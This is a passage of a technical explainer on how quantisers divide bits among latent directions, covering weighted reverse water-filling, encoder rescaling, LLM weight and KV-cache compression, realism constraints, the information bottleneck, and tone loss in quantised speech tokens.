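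The extreme case is to train the encoder without a quantiser and fit a codebook to the frozen latents afterwards. Lu and colleagues ask why this is not standard practice, since it would take less computation. They tentatively suggest that quantisation during training stops the autoencoder from learning to copy its input. In *NSVQ* they use nearly the opposite schedule, training the encoder with the quantiser first and freezing the encoder once the commitment loss has stopped falling for ten epochs. Most of the benefit came before the freeze. Adding their codebook corrections to joint training lowered rFID from 3.74 to 2.24, and the later phases lowered it to 2.10.

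In *Mitigating Premature Discretization with Progressive Quantization for Robust Vector Tokenization*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues propose changing the latents smoothly from continuous to discrete during training. In the solvable model, gradually reducing the number of bits would preserve weak directions for the same reason as a warm-up does, provided the rate stayed above each direction's threshold until the encoder had learned that direction.

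## What changes when error is not counted by variance

The ideal 6-bit code for the running example, with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, gives component 4 no bits, partly because bits are scarce and partly because plain squared error weights error equally in every direction. At the same rate, a different measure of error can give component 4 more than two bits.

### Weighted squared error

Let w_j be the cost of a unit of squared error in component j. After R_j bits, a Gaussian component still has error λ_j 2^(−2R_j), so the problem becomes

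$$\text{minimise}\;\sum_j w_j\lambda_j 2^{-2R_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j R_j = R,\;\; R_j\ge 0 .$$

This is the unweighted problem with w_jλ_j in place of λ_j, so the same Lagrangian argument gives

$$w_jD_j = \min(w_j\lambda_j,\theta),\qquad R_j = \max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac12\log_2\frac{w_j\lambda_j}{\theta}\Big).$$

Active components now all have the same weighted error θ. Their unweighted errors are θ/w_j, so the code describes a component more precisely when its weight w_j is larger.

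Suppose an error in component 4 is weighted 64 times as heavily as the same error in any other component. The products of variance and weight are then 16, 4, 1 and 16. At 6 bits, all four components are active, and the water level is (16·4·1·16)^(1/4)·2^(−3), or about 0.71.

| Component | Variance × weight | Bits, plain rule | Weighted error | Bits, weighted rule | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
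| 1 | 16 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| Total | | 6 | 16.75 | 6 | 2.83 |

The threshold still applies with the weights, but different components meet it. Component 4 now receives bits however low the total rate, while component 3 needs more than 5 bits in total, up from 3. At 4 bits, the ideal code would discard component 3, although its variance is four times that of component 4.

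### Rescaling the latents

A tokeniser's quantiser uses plain distance, but the encoder can build the weights into the latents. If the encoder multiplies coordinate j by √w_j and the decoder divides by the same number, the plain squared error between the scaled latents equals the weighted error. An encoder can obtain any division of bits by scaling, because ordinary reverse water-filling assigns R_j bits to direction j if its latent variance is proportional to 4^(R_j).

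The next table shows the running example at 6 bits under four scalings. In each case the channel minimises plain squared error in the latents, and the decoder undoes the scaling.

| Latent variances | Bits for components 1 to 4 | Plain error in the data | Weighted error in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 1, 0.25 (as in the data) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 16.75 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 (square roots) | 2.25, 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 | 1.33 | 6.89 |
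| 1, 1, 1, 1 (equalised) | 1.5 each | 2.66 | 4.63 |
| 16, 4, 1, 16 (weighted) | 2.25, 1.25, 0.25, 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.83 |

An encoder that equalises the variances, a step often called whitening, keeps every direction at any bit rate. The error in each component is an eighth of its variance, so the plain error is 21.25/8, or about 2.66, compared with 1 for the best code. But equalising also reduces the weighted error from 16.75 to 4.63 without using the weights. Whatever the weights are, the weighted error is an eighth of what it would be with no bits. That could be worth the extra plain error if some low-variance directions matter and nobody knows which.

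How much variance a component has in the latent space therefore depends partly on the encoder. All four encoders in the table keep the same information before quantisation, but component 4's share of the latent variance ranges from 1% to 43%.

The solvable model of training suggests that an encoder can learn a suitable scale. Suppose the output loss counts component j with weight w_j. The weight then multiplies the reconstruction terms in the equations for u_j and v_j but leaves the commitment term unchanged. A surviving direction settles where u_jv_j = 1 and w_jv_j = βu_j, so its latent variance is

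$$u_j^2\sigma_j^2 = \frac{w_j\sigma_j^2}{\beta}.$$

Apart from the common factor 1/β, this is the product that weighted reverse water-filling uses. The loss weight also helps a direction that has fallen below the water level. At β = 1, such a direction stays frozen if all the loss weights are equal. If its loss weight is 64, its encoder weight grows until it is 64 times the decoder weight, which should bring component 4 back above the water level in this example. The model therefore predicts that an output loss that strongly penalises errors in a weak direction can protect that direction, even though the quantiser still uses plain distance.

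Perceptual losses such as VQGAN's weight errors differently from image to image, because the same error can be obvious in one and invisible in another. Linder and Zamir (1999), in *High-Resolution Source Coding for Non-Difference Distortion Measures*, studied errors of the form ‖M(x)(x − y)‖², where the matrix M depends on the input x. When errors are small, the best code passes x through a function whose derivative is M(x), encodes the result with plain squared error, and then applies the inverse function. For example, if x is a positive number and only relative error matters, M(x) is 1/x and the function is the logarithm.

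For vectors, a suitable function may not exist. The result also applies only at high rates, where every direction is active. It supports viewing an encoder as turning a complicated error measure into plain distance, but it can't determine which directions a 12-bit code should drop.

### Compressing language models

In language-model compression, engineers can measure the weights directly. A neuron multiplies a stored vector W by an input vector X. If a compressed version Ŵ replaces W, the average squared error in the neuron's output is

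$$(W-\hat W)^\top\,\Sigma_X\,(W-\hat W),\qquad \Sigma_X=\mathbb{E}[XX^\top].$$

Harbuzova and colleagues model the entries of W as independent Gaussians of equal variance, which they consider a good match to real models. W then has the same variance in every direction, so the eigenvalues of Σ_X alone determine the bit allocation. For example, if the inputs always lie along one line, all the bits should describe W along that line.

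In practice, each layer has different inputs, but the hardware that decodes Ŵ needs a fixed codebook. Harbuzova and colleagues prove that one codebook can serve every Σ_X with at most 0.11 extra bits per number, provided the encoder is given Σ_X. Their proof does not show how to construct this codebook. In their error formula, a direction with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λT) of its error, where T depends on the rate, so the error falls in every direction with a positive eigenvalue. Avoiding a hard cut-off need not add much error. With eigenvalues in the proportions 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and 6 bits for every four numbers, the total error is 1.05, compared with 1 for reverse water-filling, and the weakest direction keeps 58% of its error instead of all of it.

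*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted error to store one model that can run at several precisions. It multiplies the weight matrix **W** by a matrix **X** of sample inputs, so that plain squared error on the product **WX** equals weighted error on **W**. Ordinary reverse water-filling then applies along the principal axes of **WX**.

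They prove that for Gaussian weights a code can send its bits in stages and be optimal after each stage. Active directions stay active as the rate rises, so all the earlier bits remain useful. Their practical method trains several codebooks whose codewords add up, so a device short of memory can leave out the last codebooks.

*SPECTRA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral allocation to the key-value cache, the vectors that a language model stores for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The method finds the principal directions of the keys and values the model produces on sample text, divides the bits among them by reverse water-filling, and drops the directions that receive none. In the keys, a quarter of the directions held 96% of the energy. At an average of one bit per direction, giving more bits to stronger directions reduced the error in the attention output by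 a median factor of 1.6 compared with equal bits, and by a factor of up to 5.5 in some layers.

On eight long-context tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 54.00 with the cache compressed 7.7 times. The uncompressed model scored 53.24, and the rival methods TurboQuant and RotateKV scored 47.11 and 45.97 at 8 times compression. The apparent gain over the uncompressed model comes from one code-completion task; the average over the other seven tasks was unchanged.

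SPECTRA's lead over its best rival, OTT, was much smaller. OTT scored 52.76 at 7.1×, and on Mistral-7B it slightly outscored SPECTRA, with 52.23 at 7.1× against 51.17 at 7.7×. The equal-bit comparison is better evidence for spectral allocation than these scores, because the complete systems differ in many other ways.

The method's scaling is close to that in the square-root row of the table above. Zhang and colleagues reject full whitening because it would give every stored coordinate the same variance, leaving the bit allocator no basis for ranking them. They instead give each coordinate a variance equal to the square root of the energy it contributes to the keys. Their allocation formula minimises squared error in the stored coordinates, so it spreads bits more evenly than the best code for the keys would. In the running example, this scaling gives a squared error in the keys of 1.33, against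 1 for the best code. It might still suit attention, which doesn't depend only on squared error in the keys.

### Outputs that must match the data's distribution

A realism requirement changes the allocation without weighting any direction. Qian and colleagues find that every component then receives a positive rate, assuming Gaussian data and unlimited common randomness, meaning random numbers that the encoder and decoder share in advance and that do not count towards the rate. They measure the difference between the input and output distributions by Kullback-Leibler divergence or by squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the least average squared movement that turns one distribution into the other. But if the limit on this difference is loose enough, ordinary reverse water-filling returns. For the running example at 6 bits, a squared Wasserstein-2 limit above 0.27 does not change the allocation.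 The missing component 4 contributes 0.25 of that 0.27.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) solve the problem for limited shared randomness in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*. Without shared randomness, ordinary reverse water-filling is again the best allocation, however strict the realism requirement, and matching the source distribution exactly doubles the squared error. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (2025) cites a more general result that, for any source, an exact match without shared randomness at most doubles the squared error.

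| Requirement at 6 bits | Bits for components 1 to 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Exact match, unlimited shared randomness | 2.87, 1.89, 0.97, 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Exact match, no shared randomness | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the decoder draws component 4 at random with variance 0.25. The output then has the right spread in that direction, so it can look realistic even though it carries no information about the input's component 4. The error in that direction rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

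For an exact match with C bits of shared randomness, the cut-off formula of Wang and colleagues reduces to a simple rule. Component m is active when

$$R+\tfrac12 C > R_m ,$$

where R_m is its ordinary threshold. Each shared random bit thus counts as half a bit towards activating a component. Component 4 has a threshold of 6 bits, so at a rate of 5 bits it needs more than 2 bits of shared randomness.

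Even with unlimited shared randomness, a positive rate may be too small to matter. Under the formulas of Qian and colleagues for an exact match at very low rates, each component receives bits in proportion to the square of its variance, so component 4 would get about 1/4,400 of them. Wang and colleagues also show that the ordinary allocation can be kept if the decoder alone adapts to the realism requirement. The resulting error is never more than about a third above the optimum. In the example with unlimited shared randomness, the error is 1.27, compared with 1.10 for the best allocation.

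*Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, 2026), a tutorial, calls infinite common randomness "rather idealized" and notes that generative compressors use small shared seeds or deterministic decoders. VQGAN has a deterministic decoder, so it is closer to the cases with little or no shared randomness. Its adversarial loss may make images look more realistic, but this theory gives little reason to expect it to restore bits to low-variance latent directions.

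### Information about a target

A downstream task can supply its own measure of importance. The information bottleneck is a method that compresses an input while preserving what it reveals about a target, such as the input's category. In the Gaussian case it uses the directions in which the input correlates most with the target, which need not be the principal components. Let κ be the fraction of the variance in one of these directions that the target leaves unexplained, so that 1 − κ is the squared correlation. If the ideal channel spends r bits on this direction, its output carries

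$$I(r)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,2^{-2r}}$$

bits of information about the target. The variance of the direction does not appear in the formula.

Suppose one direction has variance 16 and a squared correlation of 0.1 with the target, while another has variance 0.25 and a squared correlation of 0.9. Given 3 bits, reverse water-filling allocates all of them to the first direction, which yields 0.07 bits of information about the target. Allocating them to the second would yield 1.57 bits, about twenty times as much.

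The best allocation still ignores directions whose squared correlation is below a threshold, because the first small fraction of a bit given to a direction yields information at the rate 1 − κ, which is its squared correlation. Each direction can yield at most ½ log₂(1/κ) bits of information, however many bits the code gives it. Once a direction is near this limit, further bits yield more information elsewhere, which tends to keep more directions active.

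Binucci and Banelli (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization*, tested this kind of allocation with a slightly different noise model. They simulated 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs and 70-dimensional targets, with total budgets of 50 to 250 bits. Allocating bits by information about the target gave more accurate predictions of the target than reverse water-filling at every budget and kept more components active. The advantage grew with the budget.

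The reverse water-filling baseline was stronger than usual because it used latents that the information bottleneck had already scaled. In those latents, variance depends only on how well each direction predicts the target. The experiment therefore compares two ways of dividing bits among directions already ranked by relevance. Reverse water-filling on the input's principal components could do much worse, because those components may have little to do with the target.

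For data that are not Gaussian, Binucci and Banelli replace the reconstruction term in the VQ-VAE loss with a term that rewards accurate prediction of the target. The codebook and commitment terms are still squared distances, so the quantiser will still discard useful directions unless the encoder gives them enough variance. This neural version clearly outperformed their Gaussian design at inferring the three-dimensional positions of 17 body joints from two-dimensional ones. They attribute its advantage mainly to the non-linear encoder, so the result does not isolate the effect of the new loss.

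### Lexical tone in speech tokens

Quantisation can damage lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. In Mandarin and Yorùbá, words with the same consonants and vowels can differ only in tone. Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, took latents from frozen HuBERT speech models, which learn by predicting hidden stretches of sound. They quantised the latents in several ways and trained small classifiers to identify vowels and tones from the codewords. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The bit counts are upper limits per frame, calculated from the codebook sizes.

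| Representation | Bits | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous latents | – | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| k-means, 500 codewords | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Neural quantiser, 500 codewords | 9.0 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Two-stage k-means, 50 + 450 | 14.5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Four-stage neural quantiser, 4 × 125 | 27.9 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

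With ordinary k-means, the Mandarin vowel score stayed at 0.99 while the tone score fell from 0.94 to 0.70. The encoder was frozen and its continuous latents still encoded tone well, so the tone information was lost in quantisation.

It is less clear that tone was lost because it lies in low-variance directions. Osakuade and King state a "belief" that vowel and consonant identity has much higher variance than tone in these latents, but they did not measure either variance. Their two-stage method is consistent with this explanation. It first assigns one of 50 codewords to the average of each speech segment, subtracts that codeword, and then clusters what remains, where tone should be more prominent. But the second stage also adds bits, which would help under many explanations.

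The quantised rows all have about the same total number of codewords across stages, but they differ in the number of bits. Four stages of 125 codewords give 125⁴ combinations, or 27.9 bits. Elsewhere in the paper, a single k-means codebook of 5,000 entries, which uses 12.3 bits, outperforms the four-stage quantiser on Mandarin tone with a score of 0.87. Multi-stage codes may still suit a language model that requires a small vocabulary, but these results do not show that they preserve tone better at the same bit rate.

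Timing may also matter, because Mandarin tones are partly changes in pitch over a syllable and k-means treats each frame separately. Averaging the frames of each vowel before clustering lowered the Mandarin tone score further, to 0.57. Some of the loss may therefore come from small errors in individual frames that blur the pitch contour, even if tone does not have especially low variance within a frame.

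A direct test would be to find the directions that best separate the tones, measure the latent variance along them, and compare it with the error that k-means leaves there. If those directions have low variance and k-means leaves nearly all of it as error, the variance explanation would be much stronger. Stretching the same directions before running k-means with 500 codewords would then test the weighted water-filling remedy without adding bits. The tone score should rise, though the vowel score may fall.
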